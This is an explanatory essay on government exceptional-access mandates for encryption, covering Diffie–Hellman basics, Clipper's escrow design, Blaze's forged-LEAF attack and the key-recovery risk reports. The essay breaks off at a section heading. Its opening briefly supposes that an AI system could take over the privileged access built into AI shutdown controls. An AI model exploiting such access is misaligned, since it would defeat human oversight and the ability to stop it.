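# Exceptional-access mandates as security risks: from the Clipper chip to AI

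## What exceptional access is and why governments ask for it

Exceptional access is a built-in way for authorities to read data that its owner has encrypted, outside the normal use of the system. Governments have asked for it since the early 1990s, first for telephones and later for messaging apps, smartphones and cloud storage, because encryption can prevent police from reading data even when they have a valid warrant. Many computer security researchers oppose such mandates because they believe others could also exploit the access built for police, making everybody's data less safe. The same argument applies to security software and proposed shutdown controls for AI systems, which also depend on privileged access that an intruder might take over. That intruder could itself be an AI system.

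### One message, from phone to phone

Suppose Maya sends Tom the message "Meet at six". Her phone feeds the message (the plaintext) and a key, which is a random number typically 128 or 256 binary digits long, into a published procedure called a cipher. The cipher produces ciphertext, which looks like noise. Tom's phone can reverse the procedure if it has the same key. This is called symmetric encryption because the same key encrypts and decrypts. It is fast, and phones use it for nearly all bulk data. But both phones need the key before they can start, and Maya can't safely send it over a network she fears somebody is tapping.

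Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, avoids this problem. Tom's phone generates a public key, which it gives to anyone who asks, and a matching private key, which it keeps. Only the private key can decrypt what the public key has encrypted. Because public-key operations are slow, Maya's phone can generate a session key, a temporary symmetric key for this one conversation, and send it to Tom's phone encrypted with his public key. It then uses the session key to encrypt the messages.

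Under that scheme, an eavesdropper who records all the traffic and steals Tom's private key two years later can unwrap every session key and read every old message. Modern messengers therefore let the phones agree on a session key without sending it. The classic method is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a toy example, both phones know two public numbers, 23 and 5. Maya's phone picks a secret number, 3, computes $5^3 = 125$, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. Tom's phone picks 7 and sends 17, the remainder when $5^7$ is divided by 23. Maya's phone then raises 17 to the power 3, and Tom's raises 10 to the power 7. Both divide by 23 and get the remainder 14, which becomes the shared key. In general, the phones exchange $g^a \bmod p$ and $g^b \bmod p$ and both arrive at $g^{ab} \bmod p$. An eavesdropper sees only 23, 5, 10 and 17. Working back to the secret numbers is easy with numbers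 this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, security depends on nobody being able to do it in a useful time.

(That is an assumption, and assumptions of this kind can fail. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).)

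Forward secrecy means that a later theft of long-term keys does not expose earlier messages. Phones achieve this by generating fresh secrets for every session and deleting them afterwards, along with the session key. The long-term keys are used only to prove each user's identity.

Whether the company can read the message then depends on which machines hold the session key. In many older services, Maya's phone shares one key with the company's server and Tom's phone shares another. The server decrypts the message and encrypts it again on the way through, so the company can read it and hand it to the police. With end-to-end encryption, only the two phones have the key. The company passes along ciphertext, though it still knows who wrote to whom and when (the metadata). It also usually runs the directory from which Maya's phone fetches Tom's public key, and Maya has to trust that the key is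 really his. According to the European Commission, around 70% of popular chat platforms have implemented end-to-end encryption. A phone can protect stored data in the same way, by encrypting its own memory, or files before they go to the cloud, with keys that the manufacturer never holds.

Key escrow gives a third party a copy of a decryption key or a way to recover it. In the example, Maya's phone could encrypt a second copy of each session key with an escrow agent's public key and attach it to the message. Police with a warrant would ask the agent to decrypt that copy. Maya and Tom would notice nothing. The scheme undoes forward secrecy, because the agent can still recover keys that the phones have deleted.

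### The term and the dispute

The phrase "exceptional access" goes back to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies Press, 1996). Its third chapter, *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, uses the term for cases where somebody with proper authority needs to read encrypted data and has a means of doing so. The access is exceptional rather than routine because the original sender and receiver did not plan on this reader. The committee had three such readers in mind: a government with a court order, an employer who needs an absent employee's files, and a user who has lost a key. Employers and users often want the access for their own benefit and can arrange it themselves. The dispute is about government access, and about laws that would require makers of encrypted products to provide an access point, meaning the key,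 interface or function through which exceptional access is exercised.

The dispute over exceptional access began in the 1970s with US controls on the export of strong encryption. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys it would hold in escrow, and around 2000 it gave up on escrow and relaxed the export controls. The demand for access returned in 2014 and 2015 with speeches by FBI Director James Comey and British Prime Minister David Cameron. In November 2026 a British tribunal confirmed that the government had served Apple with a secret notice about iCloud encryption (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The EU has extended its chat-scanning regime (*EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, Euronews, 2026). The US Congress may soon vote on a defence bill containing the STOP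 CSAM Act, which Mullin calls a threat to users of encrypted messaging (*Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, 2026).

### The governments' case

The fullest American statement of the case for exceptional access is still Comey's (2014) speech *Going Dark*. "Going dark" is the FBI's name for having the legal authority to read something but lacking the technical ability. Comey argued from the rule of law. A judge can order the search of a closet or a safe, and investigators can eventually open it. He warned that encryption by default could keep them out permanently, so that a court order "may amount to nothing more than a piece of paper". Comey insisted that the FBI wanted no new authority to intercept, only the ability to use the authority it had. Since 1994 the law had required telephone carriers to build in wiretapping functions, but it did not cover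 most newer communication services.

The British government makes a similar argument today. After the Apple ruling, its spokesperson compared iCloud data to a suspect's home, parcel or car, all of which a judge can let the police search. The spokesperson added that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and independent judges, not to "the boardrooms of technology companies", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The argument has force because when Apple or Meta switches on end-to-end encryption for everybody, it decides a question of public policy that no electorate has voted on.

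Opponents usually reply that police have other sources, but Comey argued that each has limits. Metadata shows who called whom but not what they said. Cloud backups help only if the suspect makes them, and the people with most to hide are the most likely to opt out. Guessing the password fails against strong encryption, and some phones erase the key after too many attempts. A suspect ordered to reveal a password may choose a 30-day sentence for contempt over the risk of a 30-year sentence for producing child pornography. The 1996 committee noted that older methods have drawbacks too, since defence lawyers attack the credibility of informants and planting a hidden microphone puts an agent at risk.

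Governments seek this access to investigate grave crimes. The FBI told that committee that wiretaps had stopped a Chicago gang, acting for the Libyan government, from shooting down an airliner. Comey described a sex offender in Louisiana who lured a 12-year-old boy from his home and murdered him. Evidence from the killer's phone and the victim's helped convict him. Comey also said that phone data had cleared several Kansas teenagers of rape. Child abuse investigations depend on more than warrants, since many start when a company finds abuse images in its users' messages and reports them. A company that cannot read the messages has much less to report. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2026 that end-to-end encrypted apps had become a prominent channel for such offenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy* (2026).

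Comey rejected the term "back door", saying "We want to use the front door, with clarity and transparency". He granted that attackers exploit any vulnerability they find, but argued that engineers should plan for access while they design a product because that is safer than improvising after a court order arrives.

Comey's speech does not show how often encryption causes an investigation to fail. In the cases he described in detail, investigators did get the evidence, as he said himself, so those cases show only that phones matter to investigations.

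### How often encryption blocks an investigation

The best regular count of how often encryption blocks investigators covers American wiretaps in criminal cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps. Investigators met encryption in 525 of them (229 state, 296 federal) and could not decipher it in 486, or 28% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors filed no data on 329 of the wiretaps. Excluding those raises the share to about 35%. But a wiretap that picks up unreadable messages may also pick up many readable ones, so 486 is not a count of failed investigations.

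Investigators encounter encryption in a much larger share of wiretaps than they did a decade ago. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reports 13 such wiretaps in 2015, seven state and six federal. That was 0.3% of the year's 4,148 wiretaps. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 608 in 2024, roughly 27% of that year's total. The 2025 count was 525, about 30% of a smaller total.

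Even these figures may understate the problem. Amy Hess of the FBI objected in 2015 that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption do not bother to seek a wiretap (The Intercept, *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*, 2015). The number of wiretaps has since fallen by 58%, as one would expect if Hess was right, but the Administrative Office also names routine causes for the latest drop, such as a cleared backlog at the Drug Enforcement Administration. About 83% of the 2025 wiretap applications involved drugs. Terrorism and child abuse, which dominate speeches on the subject, rarely appear in the statistics, partly because the count excludes intelligence wiretaps.

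There is no reliable count of the locked phones that investigators cannot open. From 2017, FBI and Justice Department officials told Congress and the public that the bureau had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, as Pfefferkorn (2018) recounts in *Why Jimmy Can't Count*. In May 2018 the FBI admitted that its figure of 7,775 was wrong, and WLRN (2018) reported that the number was more likely between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI blamed programming errors and promised a corrected count, but according to Techdirt it had still not appeared by July 2024. In a survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Smartphones Now Involved in Nearly Every Police Investigation*, devices arrived locked in 56% of cases, but investigators may have later unlocked some of them.

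The most telling figures on child abuse come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects companies' reports in the United States. It counted 36.2 million incidents in 2023 and 29.2 million in 2024, after adjusting for a change in reporting methods, and told a Senate committee that the "likeliest factor" in the drop was end-to-end encryption on Facebook, the NZ Herald reported. The timing fits, since Facebook accounted for the biggest drop and its encryption began in December 2023. But an incident is only a lead, and nobody has published how many of the seven million missing incidents would have led police to an offender. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a total of 21.3 million for 2025, but this counts reports, which can bundle several incidents, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

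Encryption now obstructs a substantial part of live interception in the United States, and it has very likely reduced leads on child abuse. Nobody knows how many crimes go unsolved as a result. Europol has been looking for evidence of this, according to Computer Weekly's *Europol seeks evidence of encryption on crime enforcement*.

Forecasts of lost wiretap access have a poor record. In 1992 the FBI's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of criminal wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all would be useless. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, notes that police surveillance instead became far more effective. The report is right about the 1990s, but its reassurance is less convincing now than when it was written, when investigators encountered encryption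 in 13 wiretaps a year. Even so, more than thirty years after the forecast, the loss is below the 60% that the FBI expected by 1995.

### The argument against, in five steps

Abelson and colleagues do not dispute that police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance orders. Their objection concerns what a guaranteed ability to do so requires. Opponents seldom set the argument out as a chain, and the numbering and wording here are a reconstruction from their writings:

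1. **Someone must hold a standing capability.** A warrant may arrive on any day for any user, so the access point has to exist beforehand and stay in working order.
2. **Its value attracts attackers.** An access point to millions of people's data justifies an effort that no single phone would, from a foreign intelligence service or a bribed employee.
3. **Nobody can reliably restrict it to authorised users.** Software checks keys and credentials. It cannot check motives, and whoever steals the credentials gets the same access as the police. The extra code may also contain flaws that let an attacker in without them.
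4. **One compromise exposes everyone.** The access point serves all users of a product, so its loss harms them all, including those whom no court would ever have named.
5. **Users cannot detect or refuse it.** Surveillance has to be secret, and a mandate covers every compliant product, so people can neither see the risk nor shop around it.

Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. The first follows almost directly from the demand for access. The British government stresses that it "never has direct access to a company's communications systems or data", but this only means that the company holds the capability instead. Comey disputes the third step when he speaks of a "front door", and most of the technical disagreement is about this step. The Internet Society's *Solving Crime Without Breaking Encryption* (2026) takes the opposite view, stating without qualification that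 deliberate weakening "cannot be limited to specific targets". That claim is a judgement about what engineers and institutions can manage, not a mathematical result, and evidence could strengthen or weaken it.

The fourth step depends on the design. It applies exactly to a single master key, but would apply much less well to a scheme that requires police to physically hold each phone. The fifth step depends partly on how companies respond. According to Martin, Apple appears to have complied with its notice by withdrawing its strongest iCloud encryption from British users altogether. This left them with less protection, but they could at least see that it was gone.

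## The Clipper chip: how it worked and what went wrong

The Clipper chip owes its existence to a telephone accessory. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls to anyone with a matching box. It used DES, the standard American cipher of the time, and the government worried that criminals would buy it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also designs ciphers, hurriedly drew up an alternative with a built-in access point, and the government persuaded AT&T to use that instead. Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, tells the story from inside AT&T, where he was then a young researcher at Bell Laboratories. AT&T recalled the original model, and the government promised to buy a large number of the new one. (A government briefing document in the files of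 EPIC (1993), a privacy group, mentions 9,000.)

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 and adopted its design as a federal standard in February 1994. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), left use of the design voluntary, even for federal agencies.

### A call between two Clipper phones

Suppose Maya and Tom each have one of the new boxes. When Maya calls Tom and presses a button, the boxes use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on an 80-bit session key. Each box displays a four-character code computed from that key, and Maya and Tom can read the codes to each other. If the codes differ, somebody may be intercepting the call by running a separate exchange with each box.

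Each box then passes the session key to its Clipper chip. The chip generates a starting value for the cipher and a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contains an encrypted copy of the session key for the government's use. The box sends both to the other side. The receiving chip checks the LEAF and does not decrypt anything until it has a valid one. After that, the boxes digitize speech and encrypt it in both directions with the session key.

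The cipher was Skipjack, an NSA design. Its keys were 24 bits longer than DES keys, so an attacker trying every key would face about 17 million times as many. The NSA classified the design, and Skipjack came only in tamper-resistant hardware, because anyone who knew the design could have built equally strong devices without the LEAF. The government let a small group of outsiders examine it, and they reported no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor, but other cryptographers had no way to check that finding. The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

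### Inside the LEAF

The LEAF has three parts inside an outer layer of encryption:

$$\text{LEAF} = E_{K_F}\big(\,E_{K_U}(K_S)\;\|\;\text{UID}\;\|\;\text{checksum}\,\big)$$

Here $E_K(x)$ means "$x$ encrypted with key $K$", and $\|$ joins two strings of bits end to end. The first 80 bits are the session key $K_S$, encrypted with the chip's unit key $K_U$. The next 32 bits are the UID, the chip's serial number. The last 16 bits are a checksum, which the chip computes from the other data so that a receiving chip can detect tampering. The chip encrypts all 128 bits with the family key $K_F$, which is the same in every chip.

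Each chip had its own unit key, which the government held in escrow. Technicians programmed the chips in a secure facility while officers from two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, watched. A computer generated each unit key and split it into two components using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. If a unit key were 1011 and the first component 0110, the second would be 1101. Someone who stole only 0110 would learn nothing about the key, because any four-bit key could have produced that component. The real components were 80 bits long, so a thief with one of them would still have had all $2^{80}$ possible keys to try. The officers took the components away on floppy disks and locked them in safes that took two people to open.

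### How an agency with a warrant would listen

Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe the procedure in detail. Both had a stake in it, since Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of the outside reviewers. It went as follows:

1. A court authorises a wiretap on Maya's line, and the telephone company relays her calls to a monitoring site, where agents record them.
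2. The agents feed the encrypted call into a Decrypt Processor, a PC with a special circuit board and a copy of the family key. It removes the outer layer of the LEAF and displays the serial number of Maya's chip.
3. The agency sends that number to both escrow agents, with a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it lasts. A government attorney has to confirm that the wiretap is authorised.
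4. Two officers from each escrow agent carry disks with the key components to the monitoring site. The Decrypt Processor combines the components into Maya's unit key.
5. The unit key decrypts the session key, and the session key decrypts the conversation. Tom's side of the call uses the same session key, so the agents don't need his unit key. They can also decrypt the calls they recorded while they waited.
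6. When the court order expires, an agent erases the unit key and sends the escrow agents a confirmation.

Delivering the key components by courier was cumbersome, and the government planned to send them electronically so that agents could listen within two hours of presenting a valid certificate. That would have been more useful to the police, but it would also have moved the components from floppy disks in safes to computers that sent them over a communications link.

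The last step, erasing the key, was the weakest because the unit key in Maya's chip never changed, even though her boxes chose a new session key for every call. One industry organisation pointed out to NIST that whoever learned a unit key could decrypt everything the device had ever sent or would send, and that engineers could have prevented this. NIST replied in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the first chip design included no technical controls to prevent it, though later designs could. Until then, an expired warrant stopped the listening only if the agents erased the key as required.

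### Blaze's attack

Blaze wanted to know how the chips forced people to send the LEAF. The telephone boxes were awkward to experiment on, but the NSA gave him a prototype of Tessera, a plug-in computer card for encrypting email and files. The card contained Capstone, a chip with all of Clipper's functions and more, and Blaze could send it any data he liked. He reported his findings in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994).

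Tom's chip has the family key, so it can remove the outer layer of Maya's LEAF. But it doesn't have her unit key, so it can check only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside is the right one. Blaze found that the checksum stopped the obvious tricks. The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session and one in which he had changed a single bit.

But a 16-bit checksum has only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible values. Suppose Maya's software makes up 128 random bits and presents them as a LEAF. Decrypting them with the family key gives more random bits, and there is one chance in 65,536 that the 16 bits in the checksum's place happen to be correct. Maya's own card will test each candidate for her, so her software can keep guessing until one passes, which takes 65,536 tries on average. Each try took Blaze about 38 milliseconds, with the card connected to a Sun workstation:

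$$65{,}536 \times 0.038\ \text{s} \approx 2{,}490\ \text{s} \approx 42\ \text{minutes}$$

He calculated that 60 cards working in parallel would take less than 45 seconds. Maya then sends the false LEAF, Tom's chip accepts it, and they communicate with full-strength Skipjack. An agency that decrypts the LEAF finds a meaningless serial number and session key.

The attack works without Tom's cooperation or knowledge. This made it the most serious attack for the government, since Maya could escape surveillance while writing to people with ordinary equipment. Blaze built it into a file encryption program, where the search ran in the background and hardly inconvenienced the user. The attack was impractical for telephone calls, because each call had a new session key and callers would not wait 42 minutes for a connection. Denning and Smid added that the AT&T box had no interface for testing LEAFs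 and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly.

Blaze's other methods were faster but needed a partner with modified software. Maya and Tom could encrypt the LEAF a second time with a key of their own, or agree on keys in advance. They could also leave the LEAF out. Tom's chip won't decrypt without a valid LEAF, but his software can have the chip generate one for the same session key, without any search, and load it back in. The two chips then have different starting values, which in some common modes of encryption garbles only the first block of the message, so Maya's software puts a dummy block at the front. Denning and Smid were less worried about these methods, because two people determined to avoid the government can use another cipher.

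### NIST's reply

The New York Times put Blaze's findings at the top of its front page, and NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* followed on 2 June 1994. NIST said that the attacks affected only the law-enforcement feature, left users' privacy intact, and were too slow for telephone calls. (It quoted an attack time of 28 minutes from Blaze's May draft; the August version gives 42.) NIST added that its researchers had known that users could defeat the LEAF with enough trouble and had accepted this. It argued that anyone who wanted to avoid surveillance would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption.

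In a separate fact sheet, NIST (1994) explained why the checksum was so short. Industry representatives had wanted no checksum, because errors on a noisy line could make a device unusable, and agreed to one only if the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of those bits. The designers had first allowed 25 bits for the serial number but decided that several manufacturers would need 32, which left 16 for the checksum. NIST said that the production version of Tessera would have extra safeguards, and Denning and Smid mention a counter that could lock the card after too many false LEAFs. Blaze had considered this remedy and warned that an enemy who could inject noise into somebody's connection might use the counter to disable their equipment.

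NIST was right that the attack left the encryption as strong as before for the people communicating, and Blaze had said the same in his paper. He thought removing the LEAF made them, if anything, safer. The attack let users escape the government's access but did not let outsiders read anyone's calls. This distinction is easy to lose when people use Clipper as a cautionary tale, as the chip maker Nvidia does when it cites Clipper as a precedent against kill switches in AI chips.

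NIST's remark about simpler alternatives, however, weakened the case for the policy. If anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap could easily do so with other equipment, a voluntary Clipper would catch only criminals who had not thought about it. There may have been many of those, but catching them is a much less compelling goal than keeping strong encryption out of criminals' hands.

### Clipper and the five steps

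Clipper supports the first step of the argument against exceptional access, that someone must hold a standing capability. Before any warrant arrived, the government needed a store of every chip's key components, people to guard it and machines to use it. NIST's approval notice put the cost at about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

We can learn almost nothing from Clipper about whether a key database attracts attackers. In 2011 Blaze called Clipper's database a very attractive target, which is plausible, but so few people used the phones that attackers had little to gain by stealing it.

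There was also no proper test of whether the government could restrict the access to authorised users. When Denning and Smid wrote, the escrow agents had not yet released any operational keys. Blaze's attack is indirect evidence, since it shows that a researcher could defeat an access mechanism designed by the NSA through its normal interface. Frankel and Yung report other attacks on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*. A mechanism that fails to enforce access might also fail to restrict it, but that would be a different failure, and Blaze did not find one. NIST cited estimates that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the chip's hardware protection.

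The fourth step, that one compromise exposes everyone, only partly applies to Clipper. A stolen unit key would have exposed one device, and one escrow agent's store would have exposed nobody's calls. To expose everyone's calls, a thief would have needed both agents' stores and the numbers that unlocked them. All chips shared the family key, but on its own it would have revealed only which chip was making a call. This design was better than a single master key, but both escrow agents belonged to the same government, so splitting the keys between them gave little protection against the government itself.

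The fifth step concerns users who can neither detect nor refuse the access. Clipper's users could not have known when an agency was listening, but buyers knew about the access point and were free to choose another product, which nearly all of them did.

### Why the government gave up

Opposition was strong from the start. When NIST asked for comments in 1993, nearly all of the 298 it received from industry organisations and individuals were against the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the count overstates how many people had reached this view independently. Federal bodies also had doubts. Seven complained that NIST had published too little about how escrow would work, and one refused to support the standard because of the cost of replacing equipment.

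The White House was also divided. Days after the administration adopted the standard, Vice President Al Gore said that the policy had serious flaws and that who held the keys needed more thought, according to the EFF's Weitzner (1994), in *Vice President Gore Calls Recent Key Escrow Policy Announcements*. In a July letter to a congressional opponent of Clipper, Gore (1994) confined the chip to telephones and offered to work with industry on a cheaper system for computers, with no secret cipher. Markoff (1994), in *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology*, called this an abrupt reversal, but Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that the administration even considered it news. Leahy's reading seems better, because the standard had only ever covered telephone lines and Gore still wanted escrow. Leahy and Senator Ernest Hollings had also drafted a bill to withhold the programme's funding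 until it met a list of conditions, as *Clipper news* (1994) noted.

By then the chip was already failing in the market. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum, and the AT&T box sold for over $1,000, while software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost per copy. The government was the only major customer, and most of the boxes it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to the caption to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. No other company produced a full product based on the system.

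After the Clipper chip failed, the administration kept pursuing escrow. In 1996 it renamed the policy "key recovery" and proposed that private companies hold the keys. Companies that committed to key recovery could export products with 56-bit encryption for two years, when the usual limit was 40 bits. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop the idea, though it is unclear how many were serious about it. In 1997 a group of cryptographers published a report on the risks, the OECD's members declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. The administration dropped the policy around the end of that year and had relaxed the export rules by the end of the decade.

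*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, is the best study of this decision. They interviewed eleven people involved, including the NSA's former chief lawyer and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and conclude that the decisive factor was industry's warning that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could obtain the keys. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", and Denning, who did not oppose escrow, largely agreed. Richard George of the NSA disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings against the export controls and to public anger about privacy. None of the eleven named Blaze's attack as decisive, and the policy continued for three years after it.

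This evidence is not conclusive, because it rests on what eleven of the 55 people Jarvis and Martin asked remembered after a quarter of a century. But their explanation fits the dates, since the policy collapsed soon after foreign governments turned it down. It is less clear whether industry's warning was accurate. Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, thought that nobody had examined it closely, and added ruefully that "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". He thought escrow might have sold abroad if each country had held its own keys.

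Jarvis and Martin treat technical criticism as a minor influence, which is probably true of Blaze's paper but less true of security objections in general. Foreign customers were expected to refuse American products because someone else would hold the keys. That is a security objection, even if it reached the White House as a forecast of lost sales. Blaze took a similar view in 2011. He thought his paper might have hastened Clipper's end, but that escrow would have failed anyway because of the danger to the key database and the cost of special hardware.

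Blaze also argued that the police had not needed escrow. In the latest wiretap report available to him, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never kept them from the evidence. They could usually find the plaintext or the keys on a computer they could access, and he expected this to become easier as systems grew more complex. That forecast has held up poorly for American wiretaps, more than a quarter of which now involve encryption that investigators cannot decipher.

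## How guaranteed access weakens encryption: the 1997 and 2015 expert reports

Blaze had found a flaw in one design, but the government could propose another. By early 1997 it was promoting key recovery. Eleven cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, examined what all such schemes would have in common. The group also included Whitfield Diffie, co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, co-inventor of the RSA cipher. In May they published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997).

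The group began with four government requirements: access without the user's knowledge, adoption in practically all encryption products, keys within two hours at any time of day, and coverage of live communications as well as stored files. It examined how meeting them would affect security and cost, whatever the design, but did not consider whether the surveillance was worthwhile. It concluded that key recovery makes encryption "inherently less secure", more expensive and harder to use, and that building a secure key recovery system on the scale governments wanted was far beyond the field's competence. Blaze told the press that such systems were "extraordinarily hard to operate safely", according to Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997).

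Critics pointed out that companies were already developing key recovery products. The group answered in a second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), that businesses wanted something much easier to provide than guaranteed government access. A firm may need a spare key to its own files, but it rarely needs one for a telephone call, because the callers can agree on a new key. It has no reason to hide the recovery from its staff, and it can keep the spare key in a bank's safe deposit box.

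All eleven wrote *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015 with Matthew Green, Susan Landau, Michael Specter and Daniel Weitzner. They now asked whether it was possible to build in exceptional access "without creating unacceptable risk". They answered that a mandate would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because so much more depended on encryption, and they urged legislators to reject any mandate that lacked a concrete technical proposal. Since Comey and Cameron had not described a particular system, the group worked out how access might function in a global messaging app and a locked smartphone.

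### What a second copy of the key exposes

In the messaging scenario, Maya's phone encrypts each session key twice, once for Tom and once for an escrow agent. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has recorded the app's encrypted traffic for three years but has been unable to read any of it. It then breaks into the company's network and stays for 30 days, still recording, until staff discover it and shut it out.

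Without an escrow key, the old recordings stay unreadable because the phones have deleted the session keys. The intruder can attack only new conversations and must interfere with each one as it starts, for example by making the company's directory return false public keys. This attack exposes at most 30 days of messages, and users who compare keys may notice it.

Now suppose the company also holds an escrow key, and the intruder copies it on the first day. Every recorded message has its session key attached, encrypted for the escrow agent. The intruder can therefore read 1,095 days of old messages and 30 days of new ones, 1,125 days in all, without interfering with any conversation. Shutting the intruder out does not make the old messages safe again. New messages also remain at risk until every phone has switched to a new escrow key, because the intruder may still be recording traffic elsewhere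 on the network.

The agent could limit the damage by changing its key every day and deleting old keys after a while. If the intruder has $R$ days of recordings and stays for $D$ days, and the agent keeps old keys for $L$ days, then the number of days exposed by the time the intrusion ends is at most

$$D \ \text{ without escrow}, \qquad D + \min(R, L) \ \text{ with escrow.}$$

If the police may look back one year, $L$ is 365 and the total falls from 1,125 days to 395. Abelson and colleagues stated the principle without the formula, writing that if the police need to read one year back, one year's data is at risk. A government that wanted only live wiretaps could make $L$ very small. The intruder could then read messages from no more days than without escrow, but could read everybody's with much less effort.

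The 2015 group wrote that all known methods of third-party escrow were incompatible with forward secrecy. Later work has reduced this incompatibility slightly. *SafetyPin* (2020) describes a backup system in which secure hardware modules "puncture" their keys after a user recovers a backup. Each module deletes a few elements of its key so that it can no longer open that backup but can still open the others. This protects backups that have already been recovered, whereas an escrow agent's main problem is the many messages that no court will ever request. The agent would have to puncture its key for each of these messages as the message expired, and a SafetyPin module needs a new key after a certain number of punctures.

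Forward secrecy is imperfect even without escrow. Maya can write to Tom while his phone is off because the server stores one-time keys that his phone uploaded earlier. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) explains that when these keys run out in the Signal protocol, an attacker who recorded Maya's first messages and later stole two of Tom's longer-lived keys could read those messages. Full protection returns when Tom replies. This gap affects a few messages in some conversations, while a permanent escrow key would open every message in all of them.

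### A key that can read can also forge

Encryption hides a message but does not by itself stop somebody from altering it on the way. Maya's phone therefore attaches a tag, a short string of bits that it computes from the message and a secret key. Tom's phone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Modern systems often combine encryption and tagging, using one session key for both. Engineers call this authenticated encryption.

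Tom's phone accepts a message with a correct tag because only Maya's phone and his own have the key. Once an escrow agent gives the key to the police, they can encrypt "Meet at the station", compute a correct tag and send that in place of "Meet at six", and Tom's phone will accept it. A thief with a stolen key could change a payment instruction in the same way, and the bank's computer would accept it. The forger has to get into the connection during the session, so an old session key won't work, but anyone tapping a live conversation would have the current one. A defendant could also claim that the police wrote the incriminating message themselves.

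Phones could avoid this problem by using separate keys for encryption and authentication and escrowing only the encryption key. Abelson and colleagues objected that this would double the computing effort and create many opportunities for mistakes. The second objection seems more serious. Alternatively, the agent could keep the key and give the police only the decrypted text, so the agent could forge messages but the police could not. The forgery problem is therefore an argument against careless forms of access. It is weaker than the argument from forward secrecy, which applies to any scheme that lets the police read old messages.

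The 1997 group had raised a related problem with signature keys, which people use to sign contracts and authorise payments. Nobody needs a spare copy of these keys, since an owner who loses one can revoke it and get another, and surveillance does not require them. But some keys both sign and encrypt, and if an escrow system collected them, a thief who stole them from it could sign in other people's names.

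### Two hours, day or night

A valuable key is safest when it is kept offline or split among several people. Clipper's escrow agents did both, using floppy disks and safes. But the 1996 US rules for key recovery required agents to answer requests within two hours, at any time of day, and a British proposal allowed only one hour.

Abelson and colleagues noted in 1997 that, before the deadline, a key-recovery agent would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates for which the order was valid. It would then have to recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send requests, so the agent's staff could not know the officers personally and would have to rely on something like digital signatures. Anyone who stole one officer's signature key could forge requests for many other people's keys. The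 deadline would leave little time to investigate a request that looked odd.

Rapid access also requires a network between the agencies and the agents, which the group thought in 1998 would be extraordinarily difficult to secure. The 2015 report goes further, claiming that rapid access makes it impractical to split keys or store them offline.

This argument is convincing for offline keys but less so for split ones. Two agents can each keep half a key online and answer quickly, as the government had planned for Clipper. The 1997 report objected more modestly that splitting at least doubles the agents' costs and that somebody still has to assemble the whole key somewhere. The deadline was also a policy choice. Police looking for a kidnapped child need an answer within hours, but they can often wait a week to open a dead suspect's phone. The group doubted that even a one-day deadline would solve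 the problem, though some later designs deliberately make access slow.

### Flaws that nobody is in a position to find

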